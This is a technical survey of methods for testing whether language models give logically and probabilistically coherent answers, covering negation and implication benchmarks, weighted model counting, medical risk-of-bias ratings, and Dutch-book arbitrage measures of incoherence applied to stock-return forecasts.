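The truth table for "implies" would forbid more than this. It makes "P implies Q" true whenever P is false, so a model that says no to both the gale and the conditional violates it. But those answers are reasonable for someone who expects a calm day and believes the ferry sails in any weather. People often use "if" this way, so testing against the full truth table will produce false alarms.

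Many benchmarks state the premises in the question instead of asking the model whether it accepts them, as in Gu and Chen's question about rain and wet ground. The model does not need to believe that it is raining, so the test measures whether it can draw a conclusion, not whether its own beliefs are consistent.

### Text or token probabilities

A tester can look for "yes" or "no" in the text a user would see, or take the probabilities of the reply's first token and divide the probability of "yes" by the combined probability of "yes" and "no". The second method gives a graded answer from a single query, which would take many repeats with text, but it measures only how the model would begin its reply, before any reasoning.

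The two methods can give very different results for the same model. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) used 480 pairs of questions, one asking whether a label was correct and the other whether it was not. For Qwen3.8-27B, the first-token probabilities favoured "no" on both questions in 196 pairs and "yes" on both in 4, a violation rate of 42%. The model's written answers had a violation rate of 12% and leaned the other way, with "yes" to both questions in 47 pairs and "no" to both in 10.

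Random variation is too small to explain the first-token result. The two probabilities in a pair should add up to 1, but their sum was off by 0.293 on average, while repeats of the same question differed by only about 0.005. The paper also tested a decision model called Jev, whose sums were off by 0.064 on average and which gave contradictory answers in 32 pairs (7%).

A test of what users will see should use the model's written answers. Token probabilities suit questions about what a model has learned. Violation rates from the two methods are not comparable.

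### Rewording questions that the model gets right

In April 2026, Gu and Chen tested chat models on 350 families of five questions and read the answers from the generated text. They counted a family as consistent only if all five answers were correct, so scoring requires knowing the correct answers. A model whose five answers were all wrong but compatible with one another would fail.

GPT-5.4-mini answered 98.9% of the base questions correctly but passed only 60.3% of the families. If it had made independent errors at the same rate on the reworded questions, it would have passed about 95% (0.989⁵). Rewording therefore caused most of its failures. It scored 72.4% on contrapositives and 84.6% on double negations, but 98.7% on questions that were only changed to the passive voice. OpenAI's o4-mini, which reasons before it answers, got 98.6% of the base questions right and passed 96.9% of the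 families. With independent errors it would have passed 93%, so there is no sign that rewording hurt it.

GPT-5.4 passed 86.6% of the families, both with its reasoning setting off and with it on high. The equal totals hide large changes within the categories:

| Category (50 families each) | Consistent, reasoning off | Consistent, high reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Nested negation | 50% | 94% |
| Conditional fallacies | 84% | 98% |
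| Propositional logic | 86% | 100% |
| Quantifiers ("all", "some") | 92% | 20% |
| Syllogisms | 94% | 94% |
| Multi-step inference | 100% | 100% |
| De Morgan's laws | 100% | 100% |

Nested negation was clearly the hardest category without reasoning. One of its questions puts three negations in front of "cats are mammals", so the correct answer is no. With 50 families per category, the margin of error is about 14 points for a score of 50% and 10 points for a score of 85%. Conditional fallacies and propositional logic differ by one family, or 2 points.

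With high reasoning, GPT-5.4 answered "Cannot be determined" to 119 of the 250 questions about quantifiers. All 119 answers were wrong, and the other 131 were right. Gu and Chen call this overcautious hedging, but when a question asks what follows from stated premises, "Cannot be determined" is a claim that they imply neither the statement nor its negation. A model contradicts itself if it gives this answer to one wording and "yes" to an equivalent one. If it gives this answer to all five wordings, it is wrong but consistent. The score does not separate the two cases.

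Gu and Chen also tried chain-of-thought prompting, which tells the model to think step by step. It raised GPT-5.4-mini from 60.3% to 61.7% and left GPT-5.4 at 86.6%. They conclude that the gap reflects the models' abilities and not how testers prompt them. But the reasoning setting raised GPT-5.4-mini to 85.4%, which is hard to reconcile with that conclusion. The model could evidently handle most of the reworded questions when it could reason in the way its developers had trained it to.

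### Where the "not" goes

The wording of a negation can affect a model's accuracy even when the meaning stays the same. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* tested 29 models, most of them with reasoning switched off, and took the first word of each reply as the answer. The models were right 52.3% of the time when the question contained "incorrect" or "invalid", but 33.6% of the time when it contained "not correct" or "not valid".

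The effect was largest in some of the strongest models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 78.5% to 17.5%, and its share of yes answers rose from 23.5% to 84.5%. The model apparently read "Is it not correct that …?" as a request for agreement. A tester who records that yes as a denial of the claim will find false contradictions. It is safer to negate the claim itself and ask about both versions with the same wording, as in the question about a day without a gale.

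A tendency to favour one answer regardless of the question also affected the results. The benchmark reports each model's accuracy on questions whose correct answer is yes or on those whose correct answer is no, whichever is lower. Coin flips would score 50%, and only nine of the 29 models did better. The best was Gemma 4 31B, with 67.5%. Qwen3 0.6B, which answers yes to almost everything, scored 9.5%, although its overall accuracy was 54.8%.

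Negation can also be tested on questions that don't have a yes-or-no answer. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* asks open questions with and without a negation, and looks at the cases where the model got the original right. The negation rules out that answer, so the model must give a different one. Open and commercial models both struggled to do this. They also tended to give one particular answer whenever a question contained a negation. A model may therefore pass only because this habitual answer differs from the original one, and it is much more likely to fail when the two are the same.

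A model may process a negation correctly and still give a wrong answer. In *How Language Models Process Negation*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found components in open models that handle negation correctly. Attention modules in the later layers then promote simple shortcuts that override these components, and removing those modules greatly improved the answers. In Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, the main mechanism for handling negation builds a representation of the whole negated phrase, so that "not gas" promotes liquids and solids. Another mechanism suppresses concepts related to the word after "not".

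### Weighted model counting and base models

Richardson and colleagues tested base models, which are trained to predict the next token but not trained further to answer questions. Their framework, ModelLog, expresses each requirement as a logical formula and calculates how well the model's token probabilities satisfy it. They used it to build a set of tests called ProbCT.

One example uses the sentence "Ctenocephalides felis is a type of …", about the cat flea. If "flea" is a correct next word, so is "insect". Gemma 3 12B gives "flea" a 0.83 probability of being acceptable and "insect" 0.03. Weighted model counting lists every combination of true and false, weights each one by multiplying the probabilities, and adds up the weights of the combinations the formula allows.

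| "Flea" acceptable | "Insect" acceptable | Weight | Allowed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | 0.83 × 0.03 = 0.025 | yes |
| true | false | 0.83 × 0.97 = 0.805 | no |
| false | true | 0.17 × 0.03 = 0.005 | yes |
| false | false | 0.17 × 0.97 = 0.165 | yes |

The allowed weights add up to 0.195. Two probabilities of 0.5 would give 0.75, the chance pass rate, so the adjusted score is (0.195 − 0.75)/0.25, or −2.2. The much smaller Gemma 3 270M assigns "flea" a probability of 0.07 and "insect" 0.78, so its total allowed weight is 0.985 and its adjusted score is 0.94.

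ModelLog adjusts the raw token probabilities because many words could come next, so even a good one may have a low probability. It multiplies the odds of each word by an estimate of how many words are plausible at that point. For example, a small model gives "airplane" a probability of 0.0055 after "A computer is not an", with about 53 plausible words. The formula turns this into about 0.23, though the paper reports 0.58.

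Each result below is the share of examples on which a model scored better than chance. The last column uses a stricter formula that also requires both statements in the implication to be true.

| Model | Negation | Transitivity | Implication | Implication, both statements true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 270M | 18.5% | 81.0% | 79.7% | 39.5% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 19.2% | 40.4% | 45.2% | 40.7% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 23.1% | 52.7% | 68.7% | 60.8% |
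| Llama 3.1 8B | 22.7% | 35.2% | 50.0% | 43.9% |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 17.2% | 76.4% | 82.8% | 51.6% |
| Qwen3 14B | 20.9% | 56.4% | 64.1% | 53.3% |

In all three families, the largest model did worse than the smallest on implication and on transitivity (here, chains of categories). Richardson and colleagues warn against concluding that larger models reason worse. In the flea example, the small model passes because it wrongly gives a low probability to the premise that the animal is a flea, and an implication with a false premise is always satisfied. When the formula also requires both statements to be true, the decline disappears for Gemma and Qwen, but not for Llama.

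The way the test reads probabilities also puts larger models at a disadvantage. "Flea" and "insect" compete to be the next word of the same sentence, and a writer who knows the animal will usually write "flea". The correction for plausible words multiplies the odds of both by the same factor, so it cannot change which is more probable. If the broader word is at least as probable as the narrower one, the weight is never below 0.75, because p(1 − p) is never more than 0.25. A model that scores below chance on an implication has therefore always given the narrower word the higher probability. Gemma 3 270M gave the broader word the higher probability in 64.7% of examples, and Gemma 3 12B did so in 30.1%. The larger model might well say yes if asked directly whether a cat flea is an insect.

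The low negation scores do not depend on size. If p and q are the probabilities for a statement and its negation, the weight is p(1 − q) + q(1 − p), which equals ½ − ½(1 − 2p)(1 − 2q). It exceeds one half only when one probability is above a half and the other is below. A score of 20% therefore means that in four out of five pairs the model treated "dog" the same way, as acceptable or as unacceptable, after both "A golden retriever is a" and "A golden retriever is not a". Random probabilities would pass half the time. The scores stayed low when the researchers replaced the correction with two others.

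### Verdicts that contradict their own grounds

Some implications come from a written rule, so the tester doesn't have to ask whether the model accepts them. Doctors use RoB 2, a tool from the medical research network Cochrane, to judge whether flaws in a clinical trial could have biased its result. The reviewer answers detailed questions, such as whether patients knew which treatment they were getting. A fixed chart turns these answers into a rating of low risk, some concerns or high risk for each of five areas, called domains.

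Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Follow Medical Expert Logic?*, gave this task to ten chat models. Their benchmark, LogiMed-RoB, includes 626 assessments with 22 questions each. They applied the chart to each model's answers and compared the result with the model's own rating. The two agreed in 88% of cases for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 79% for GPT 5.1 and 51% for Qwen3 32B. In the published examples, the model gives its answers and ratings in a single output, so when the two disagreed, the model had contradicted answers it had just written. This makes the test easier than one with fresh sessions.

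Gemini 3.1 Pro followed the rules at every level, from the detailed questions to the overall rating, in only 45% of the assessments. This is about what one would expect from requiring five separate agreements at once. Multiplying Gemini's agreement rates for the five domains gives 47%, which is also the share of assessments in which all five ratings agreed with the chart. Huang and colleagues instead attribute the low rate to errors that compound from one stage to the next.

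Some of the recorded contradictions may be false alarms. In one, Gemini answered that patients and carers knew which treatment was assigned, that this led to no departures from the planned care, and that the analysis was appropriate. It then rated the risk as low. Huang and colleagues count this as a violation because their chart gives "some concerns", but Cochrane's guidance gives "low" for these answers. In another, Gemini gave four domains "some concerns" and the trial as a whole "high risk". They count this as a breach of the rule that the overall rating equals the worst domain rating, although their description of RoB 2 mentions that several concerns together can raise the overall rating.

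The first example comes from the domain on departures from planned care, where agreement was lowest for eight of the ten models. The chart was still useful there. For nine of the ten models, there were more cases where only the chart's rating matched the experts' than cases where only the direct rating did.

### When yes, yes, no is reasonable

If a model answers yes to P, yes to "P implies Q" and no to Q, whether it has contradicted itself depends on what "yes" means. If "yes" means "more likely than not", the model can give these answers and still obey the laws of probability.

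Suppose the model gives P a probability of 0.6, "P implies Q" 0.6 and Q 0.2. The following distribution fits all three figures:

| Tomorrow | Probability |
|---|---|
| Gale, ferry stays in port | 0.2 |
| Gale, ferry sails | 0.4 |
| No gale, ferry stays in port | 0 |
| No gale, ferry sails | 0.4 |

The chance of a gale is 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.6. The implication is false only if there is a gale and the ferry sails, which has probability 0.4, so the implication is true with probability 1 − 0.4 = 0.6. The ferry stays in port with probability 0.2. The honest answers to the three questions are therefore yes, yes and no.

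The example does not depend on the truth-table reading of "if". If the second figure is the chance that the ferry stays in port given a gale, the chance that there is a gale and the ferry stays in port is 0.6 × 0.6, or 0.36, so the ferry could still be more likely to sail than not.

Requirements on two answers do not have this problem. P and "not P" cannot both be more than 50% likely. If Q follows from P by the meaning of the words, Q is at least as likely as P. Two claims that are each more than 50% likely must be true together in some possible case, but three need not be, as with majority answers.

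### Lotteries and prefaces

Requiring more certainty for a "yes" does not remove the difficulty. The philosopher Henry Kyburg made this point in 1961 with the lottery paradox. A lottery has 1,000 tickets and exactly one winner. Each ticket is 99.9% certain to lose, so it seems reasonable to accept that it will. But anyone who accepts this about every ticket, and also accepts that one ticket will win, holds 1,001 beliefs that cannot all be true. If "yes" required 99.99% certainty, a lottery with 100,000 tickets would create the same contradiction.

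A model that rounds its probabilities to yes or no can contradict itself within three answers. Suppose a lottery has 1,000 equally likely tickets, and the model answers yes only when a claim is more than 50% likely. It answers no when asked whether the winner is among the first 500 tickets, because the chance is exactly 50%. It also answers no when asked whether ticket 501 is the winner. But it answers yes when asked whether the winner is among the first 501 tickets, because the chance is 50.1%. These answers are inconsistent even though the model's probabilities are all correct.

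One response is that long odds justify saying only that a ticket will probably lose, not that it will lose. David Makinson's preface paradox (1965) is harder to dismiss this way. A careful author has good evidence for every claim in a book and sincerely asserts them all, but knows that long books contain mistakes and says so in the preface. The claims and the preface cannot all be true, yet each is reasonable. GPT-5.4-mini is in a similar position. It got 346 of Gu and Chen's 350 base questions right, so if it added that some of its answers were wrong, it would be correct, but its answers would then be inconsistent as a set.

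Kyburg argued in his 1970 paper "Conjunctivitis" that accepting two claims does not commit a person to accepting both together. The benchmark on probability operators includes the inference he rejected, that if A is probable and B is probable, then "A and B" is probable. Across the 29 models, accuracy on this pattern was 42.8%, the lowest of the benchmark's 13 patterns. Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemma 4 31B almost always rejected the inference when the question had no negation. Qwen3 14B rejected it every time when the premises described two people at one event, but only 4% of the time when they described one person doing two things.

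If "yes" means "probably", a test of closure requires a step that this benchmark marks as an error. A training loss that penalizes every case of answering "yes" to two premises and "no" to their conclusion would therefore teach a model to accept conclusions that its probabilities do not support.

### Closure as a rule about probabilities

The usual reply to both paradoxes is to state the requirement on probabilities instead of on accepted claims. Q can be false only if P is false or "P implies Q" is false. The chance that Q is false is therefore at most the sum of the chances that the premises are false:

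1 − p(Q) ≤ [1 − p(P)] + [1 − p(P implies Q)]

Rearranged, this gives

p(Q) ≥ p(P) + p(P implies Q) − 1.

With both premises at 0.6, Q must be at least 0.2, as in the ferry example. With both at 0.95, Q must be at least 0.9, so a model that gives Q 0.3 has contradicted itself. With both at 1, Q must be 1, which is the old requirement. The philosopher Ernest Adams extended this idea into a rule for valid arguments with any number of premises. His rule resolves the lottery paradox because doubts of 0.1% about each of 1,000 premises add up to 100%, which allows complete certainty that one ticket will win.

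However, the rule puts little constraint on the conclusion of a long argument. If ten premises each have a probability of 90%, their 10% doubts add up to 100%, so the conclusion can have any probability. The rule also requires numerical probabilities, and many users want a plain answer.

A tester who needs plain yes-or-no answers can set a higher threshold, so that "yes" means more than two thirds likely, "no" means less than one third likely, and the model may decline to answer in between. A model with coherent probabilities then cannot answer yes to P, yes to "P implies Q" and no to Q, because P, "P implies Q" and "not Q" cannot all be more than two thirds likely. For k answers that cannot all be right, the threshold is (k − 1)/k, the same as for majority answers.

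Gu and Chen's results hold on either reading, since their questions state the premises as facts and leave nothing to estimate. ModelLog's scores on two statements also hold, because coherent probabilities never score below chance there. Its transitivity test uses three statements, and coherent probabilities can then score below chance. With probabilities of 0.6, 0.6 and 0.2, which are coherent, the weight is 1 − 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.712, against a chance rate of 0.875, which gives a score of −1.3. Some of the transitivity failures may therefore reflect reasonable uncertainty.

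The model's doubt could also explain some of the contradictions in LogiMed-RoB. Suppose a domain is at low risk only if four conditions hold, and the model is 80% sure of each, independently. It says yes to all four, and the chart gives "low risk". But the chance that all four hold is 0.8⁴, or 41%, so a direct rating of "some concerns" is more likely to be right. If the models' direct ratings reflected this kind of judgement, they should match the experts' ratings more often than the chart's ratings do. Instead, they matched less often. For Qwen3 32B, the direct ratings matched in 35% of cases and the chart's ratings matched in 58%. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 68% and 71%.

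## Probabilities: testing whether a sure bet exists against the model

The rule for implications sets a minimum for one probability, given two others. Stated probabilities can be inconsistent in many other ways, and a tester who checks one rule at a time cannot be sure that the list of rules is complete. In 1937 the Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti proved a theorem that covers every kind of inconsistency. If each stated probability is a price at which anyone may bet for or against the event, a Dutch book is a set of such bets that makes a profit whatever happens. The stated probabilities are incoherent when no probability distribution over the outcomes fits them all, and de Finetti proved that a Dutch book exists exactly when they are incoherent.

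Andrews and Sarkar (2026) apply the theorem to language models in *Dutch Books for Language Models*. They compute the most profitable Dutch book against a model's answers and use its profit to measure incoherence. The bets are hypothetical, since nobody can trade with the model at these prices, and the calculation does not depend on how the events turn out.

### Finding the best guaranteed bet

Suppose the tester has asked a model for the probabilities p₁ to pₙ of n events, each in a fresh session. The tester first lists the atoms, which are the most detailed outcomes that the events can distinguish. For "rain on Saturday" and "rain on Sunday", the atoms are rain on both days, on Saturday only, on Sunday only and on neither day. The tester then builds a table M, with Mᵢⱼ = 1 if event i happens in atom j and 0 if it does not.

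The bettor then chooses a stake bᵢ for each event. The bet costs bᵢpᵢ and pays bᵢ if the event happens, so in atom j it gains bᵢ(Mᵢⱼ − pᵢ). A negative stake is a bet against the event. The guaranteed profit is the total gain in whichever atom is worst for the bettor, and the arbitrage profit is the largest guaranteed profit that any choice of stakes can achieve:

profit(p) = max over b of min over j of Σᵢ bᵢ(Mᵢⱼ − pᵢ), where Σᵢ |bᵢ| ≤ 1

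This is a linear program, which standard software solves exactly. The software finds the largest number t for which the total gain can be at least t in every atom.

Doubling every stake in a Dutch book doubles the profit, so the profit shows how large the incoherence is only when the total stake is limited. For this reason, *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026), a study of whether language models update their beliefs correctly, uses Dutch books only as a yes-or-no diagnostic.

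Suppose a model gives a ship a 50% chance of docking on Monday and a 60% chance of not docking on Monday. A bettor who sells half a unit of each bet at those prices receives 0.25 + 0.30 = 0.55 and pays out 0.50 whether or not the ship docks, for a profit of 0.05. For any event and its negation, this profit is half the difference between 1 and the sum of the two probabilities.

### Profit as a distance

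Andrews and Sarkar give an example with three answers about a stock's return on the next trading day, measured in units of its recent standard deviation. The model gave a probability of 0.4000 to a return between −1 and 0, 0.3833 to one between 0 and 1, and 0.8167 to one between −1 and 1. The two narrow ranges make up the wide one, so the first two probabilities should add up to the third, but their sum is 0.7833, which is 0.0334 too low.

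The bettor buys a third of a unit of each narrow range for 0.2611 in total and sells a third of a unit of the wide range for 0.2722. If the return falls in either narrow range, the bettor collects a third of a unit and owes the same amount. If it falls outside both, nobody owes anything. The bettor keeps the price difference of about 0.011 in every case.

The same number measures how far the model is from coherence. If the first two probabilities rise by 0.0111 and the third falls by 0.0111, both sides equal 0.8056. No smaller adjustment is enough, because the three answers together have to close a gap of 0.0334, so at least one must move by at least a third of that.

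Andrews and Sarkar prove that the two numbers always agree. The worst atom for the bettor is at least as bad as any average over atoms, so the bettor can equally well guard against the worst probability distribution π over the atoms. By the minimax theorem of game theory, it then makes no difference whether the bettor or the opponent who picks π moves first. If the opponent moves first, the bettor does best to put the whole stake on the event whose stated probability is furthest from its probability under π, and earns that gap. The opponent therefore picks the distribution that makes the largest gap as small as possible:

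profit(p) = min over π of max over i of |(Mπ)ᵢ − pᵢ|

Here (Mπ)ᵢ is the probability of event i under π. A profit of zero means some distribution matches every answer, which is de Finetti's theorem again. Dragonevskiy (2026), in *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, traces the equality to earlier work by Schervish and colleagues and by De Bona and Finger.

The stake has to cover every answer in a contradiction, so the profit from a given gap is smaller when more answers share it. If the probabilities of an event and its negation add up to 125%, the profit is 0.125. Five candidates at 25% each also add up to 125%, but the profit is only 0.05, because lowering each answer by five points makes the forecast consistent.

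### Ten checks and a market maker

Paleka and colleagues measured incoherence by guaranteed profit two years earlier, but they limited the bettor by letting prices move rather than by capping the stakes. They treat the model's probabilities as the opening prices of a logarithmic market maker, an automated trader that adjusts its price with every trade. A bettor who moves the price of an event from p₀ to p₁ earns log p₁ − log p₀ if the event happens and log(1 − p₁) − log(1 − p₀) if it does not. Because each trade moves the price, the bettor cannot repeat a winning trade without limit.

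The score for a set of answers is the largest profit that the trader can guarantee. For an event with stated probability p and a negation with stated probability q, it is

−2 log(√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q))

For the ship, p is 0.5 and q is 0.6. The trader moves the first price to about 0.449 and the second to about 0.551. If the ship docks on Monday, the trader loses 0.1065 on the first market and gains 0.1166 on the second, a profit of about 0.01. If it does not dock, the profit is also about 0.01. Paleka and colleagues set their threshold at a profit of 0.01, so a set of answers fails if it is about as incoherent as these or worse.

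Their score, the market-maker profit, ranks some violations differently from the capped-stake profit. When the probabilities are 0.5 and 0.51 instead of 0.5 and 0.6, the capped-stake profit is a tenth as large, but the market-maker profit is a hundredth as large. The market-maker profit is also much more sensitive near 0 and 1. Answers of 0.89 and 0.01 miss a total of 1 by ten points, as do the ship's answers of 0.5 and 0.6. The capped-stake profit is 0.05 for both pairs, but the market-maker profit is about 0.057 for 0.89 and 0.01 and 0.01 for the ship's answers. Paleka and colleagues wanted this difference because ten points matter more when an event is nearly certain or nearly impossible. Small contradictions in the middle of the scale produce little profit, so the three answers about the stock would give the trader about 0.0009, far below the threshold.

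They applied the score to ten kinds of linked questions, each involving two to four answers. The forecasters were models from 2024, such as GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1, with and without instructions to reason step by step. The questions from forecasting sites and news articles had all been resolved, so the researchers could also compute each forecaster's Brier score, the average of (p − y)², where y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. A positive correlation in the table means that more incoherent forecasters also tended to have worse Brier scores.

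| Check | Condition | Answers | Correlation, forecasting sites | Correlation, news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | p(P) + p(not P) = 1 | 2 | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Paraphrase | p(P) = p(Q) if P and Q mean the same | 2 | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Consequence | p(P) ≤ p(Q) if P implies Q | 2 | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| And | p(P and Q) is at most p(P) and p(Q), and at least p(P) + p(Q) − 1 | 3 | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Or | p(P or Q) is at least p(P) and p(Q), and at most p(P) + p(Q) | 3 | 0.14 | −0.24 |
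| But | p(P or Q) = p(P) + p(Q but not P) | 3 | 0.20 | 0.63 |
| Conditional | p(P and Q) = p(P) × p(Q given P) | 3 | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| And with or | p(P) + p(Q) = p(P and Q) + p(P or Q) | 4 | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| Two-step conditional | p(P and Q and R) = p(P) × p(Q given P) × p(R given P and Q) | 4 | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Expected evidence | p(P) = p(P given Q) × p(Q) + p(P given not Q) × p(not Q) | 4 | 0.20 | −0.11 |
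| All ten together | | | 0.62 | 0.49 |

The conditional and two-step conditional checks were the best guides to accuracy on both sets of questions. One possible reason is that a forecaster who hedges fails them. Paleka and colleagues point out that a forecaster who answers 50% to everything passes the checks on negation, paraphrase and expected evidence. That forecaster passes seven of the ten checks in all, failing only "but", the conditional and the two-step conditional. These three have the highest correlations on the news questions.

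The correlations rest on a small number of forecasters, and Paleka and colleagues partly attribute them to stronger models doing better at both tasks. They also correlated the Brier scores with the same models' error rates on MMLU, a general knowledge exam, and got 0.55 for the forecasting sites and 0.38 for the news, not far below the 0.62 and 0.49 for all ten checks together. They left out forecasters with a Brier score worse than 0.25, the score for answering 50% to every question, because including them would have favoured their hypothesis.

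Even the reasoning models of the time failed often. OpenAI's o1-mini crossed the threshold on 58% of negation pairs and 65% of "and with or" sets from the forecasting sites. It failed least, between 18% and 27% of the time across both sets of questions, on the "consequence" and "and" checks, which accept a range of answers instead of one exact value.

### One test for the whole set of events

A set of probabilities can pass many checks on a few answers at a time and still fit no distribution. For the three rival candidates at 50% each, any two answers are consistent, but all three add up to 150%. The linear program tests all the answers together and finds the contradiction, with a guaranteed profit of one sixth.

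Andrews argues that this kind of test is also exhaustive. By de Finetti's theorem, some probability distribution fits the answers if the profit is zero, and none does if it is above zero. Answers that fit a distribution satisfy every valid rule of probability, so when the profit is zero, no further coherence test on the same data can detect a violation. Andrews makes the same argument for Afriat's theorem about purchases. Answers that pass the ten checks of Paleka and colleagues may still violate a rule that those checks don't cover.

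The assurance covers only the events the tester asked about. Without the third answer in the stock example, the other two are coherent and the profit is zero. Adding an event can raise the profit but never lower it, because the bettor can stake nothing on the new event and keep the old bets. The distance to the nearest coherent forecast can't shrink either, because that forecast has one more answer to match. Two models are therefore comparable only if the tester asked both about the same events.

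Adding events can raise the average profit even if they have no logical connection to the old ones. Suppose a tester asks about two unrelated stocks, and the separate profits are 0.01 and 0.03. Any distribution for the first stock can go with any distribution for the second, so the profit for all the events together is the larger of the two, 0.03. This is more than the average of the separate profits, 0.02, although combining the events adds no contradiction.

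An exhaustive test can require a great deal of computation. Thirty unrelated yes-or-no questions have 2³⁰ atoms, more than a billion. Dragonevskiy describes a ladder of options between small checks and the full test, where a bettor on step k may combine at most k logically linked claims. The profit never falls as k rises, and reaches its full value once k equals the number of claims. For a fixed k, the work grows only moderately with the number of claims, but the full test is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. Andrews and Sarkar used few enough atoms to test the whole set, while Paleka and colleagues used small checks that work for questions on any subject.

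Both methods compare answers about a single moment. *Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models* (2026) extends the Dutch book to forecasts that change over time. Such a book exists if the model's value for a bet today differs from the average, under its own probabilities, of its values for that bet after the next piece of news. A bettor with limited liability can then make a sure profit of up to D/(1 + D) of the initial wealth, where D is the distance between the two sets of probabilities on a scale from 0 to 1. If D is 0.25, the sure profit is up to 20%.

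### Fifteen models forecasting stock returns

Andrews and Sarkar chose stock returns because the logical relations among the events are certain. They sampled 50 trading days between August and December 2025 and two stocks for each day. The prompt gave the model the stock's last 60 daily returns, without its name, and the model estimated the probability that the next return would fall in a given range. Four ranges, divided at −1, 0 and 1 standard deviations, can be combined into 14 events, excluding the impossible event and the certain one. The model answered each question in a fresh session.

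The 15 models included Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.5 Flash. The study collected 365,100 answers, but 345,500 came from GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI that the researchers used for all follow-up experiments. The other 14 models gave 1,400 answers each. Early trials on other data had suggested that GPT-OSS-120B was unusually coherent, and it had the lowest profit in the comparison.

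| Measure | Lowest model average | Highest model average | Pairs of models that differ reliably |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arbitrage profit | 0.002 (GPT-OSS-120B) | 0.199 (Mistral Small 3.2) | 101 of 105 |
| Brier score | 0.197 | 0.216 | 32 of 105 |

A bettor could make a profit of 0.199 from a model that gave about 70% to both an event and its negation. The average profit available against GPT-OSS-120B was a hundredth of that, but its answers were not perfectly coherent. The profit was at least 0.001 on 48 of the 100 combinations of stock and day, and at least 0.01 on six. Rounding could account for at most 0.00005, because the models reported four decimal places.

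The two measures ranked the models in much the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.91, where 1 would mean identical rankings. However, some of the models may have learned the returns, because their training data extends past the end of 2025. This could improve their Brier scores, so the correlation is less reliable than the profits, which do not depend on the outcomes.

The narrow range of Brier scores is mostly due to the questions. According to *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025), a forecaster who always states the correct long-run frequency b of an event has an expected Brier score of b(1 − b). If daily returns followed a normal distribution, a forecaster who did this for all 14 events would average about 0.205, within the 15 models' range. Even an excellent forecaster could not score much better, because the next day's return is very hard to predict.

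### Joint events and irrelevant remarks

In the follow-up experiments, GPT-OSS-120B became less coherent when the questions linked several events. Andrews and Sarkar showed it the history of two stocks at once and asked about each stock separately, then about 16 joint events such as "stock A falls sharply and stock B rises sharply". Adding the joint events raised the profit from betting against the model by 0.0024, which is more than the whole profit in the basic test. Questions that linked several days had a similar effect.

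Adding events can raise the profit but never lower it, so this result alone does not show that linked events are harder for the model. Andrews and Sarkar therefore compared sets of eight events that differed in how closely they were linked. In the linked sets, four joint events together made up one of the single-stock events, so their probabilities had to add up to that event's probability. In the other sets, each joint event belonged to a different single-stock event. The profit was higher for the linked sets, by 0.00097 for two stocks and 0.0021 for two days.

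Irrelevant remarks made a larger difference. The researchers added one of seven notes from the person requesting the forecast, and most of the notes increased incoherence significantly, some about tenfold. The strongest effects came from a note in which the person admitted knowing little about forecasting but had a gut feeling of "around 70%", and from a remark about feeling optimistic. Mentioning a phone battery at 70% or a morning coffee also raised the profit. Because the same note accompanies every question, a number such as 70% can create incoherence by pulling the answers on an event and on its negation towards 70%, so that their sum rises above 1.

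Adding useful information did not always lower the profit. A summary of how often past returns had fallen in each range lowered it, but step-by-step instructions for turning those frequencies into a forecast raised it considerably. Naming the company raised it slightly, and adding a news headline raised it more.

Random variation explains little of this incoherence. GPT-OSS-120B gave the same answer in all five repeats 95% of the time, and averaging the repeats lowered the profit only modestly. But when the model answered all 14 questions in a single session, the profit fell almost to zero. It can evidently produce coherent probabilities when it sees all the questions together, but its separate answers do not come from one coherent set.

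Andrews and Sarkar also asked about single trading days two, five and ten years ahead. The average profit was 0.0080, 0.0070 and 0.0077, more than three times the next-day figure. Nobody can compute a Brier score for these forecasts yet. Paleka and colleagues built 3,000 checks on events that will resolve in 2028 because forecasts of those events can't be scored yet either.

### A model that returns only probabilities

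Jev is a typed-decision model, which answers a question with a probability instead of text so that other software can act on the number. Incoherence is therefore a practical problem, because a program might flag a claim or ignore it depending on whether it asks if the claim is true or if it is false. *Beyond Calibration* (September 2026) tested Jev on negation and several other rules of probability, using 160 items that each had three possible labels, exactly one of which applied. Some items were pairs of sentences where the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither.

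When the researchers asked about each label separately, Jev's three probabilities added up to 1.14 on average, and to more than 1 for 159 of the 160 items. On the scale of Andrews and Sarkar, the excess alone gives a profit of about 0.047. The questions are different, so this figure does not rank Jev against their 15 models. Qwen3.8-27B, the language model in the same study, erred in the opposite direction, with first-token probabilities for the three labels that added up to 0.71 on average.

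Jev's miss on negation pairs averaged 0.064, but it was larger on hard cases than on easy ones. It was 0.142 where Jev's first answer was close to 50%, and 0.018 where that answer was at least 90% or at most 10%. Random variation between repeated calls would account for a miss of only about 0.013 overall.

Jev's probability for a label also depended on the question format, differing by 0.091 on average between the multiple-choice and yes-or-no formats. Jev can answer a multiple-choice question with a probability for each option, and those probabilities always add up to 1, so a tester who used only this format would find no incoherence. *Beyond Calibration* recommends not mixing probabilities from different formats in one decision rule.

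The company behind Jev describes it as calibrated, meaning that events to which it gives 70% happen about 70% of the time. According to Kato's *Sharp and Stable Label-Free Calibration Certificates from Logical Coherence* (2026), Jev's documentation also advised users not to expect separate answers to obey arithmetic rules. Kato shows that both statements can be true. Suppose it rains on half of all days, and a model gives rain a probability of 100% on every wet day and 0% on every dry day. These answers are always right, so they are calibrated. If the model also gives a 50% probability of staying dry every day, that is calibrated too, because half of all days are dry. The two probabilities should add up to 100%, but they add up to 150% on wet days and 50% on dry ones.

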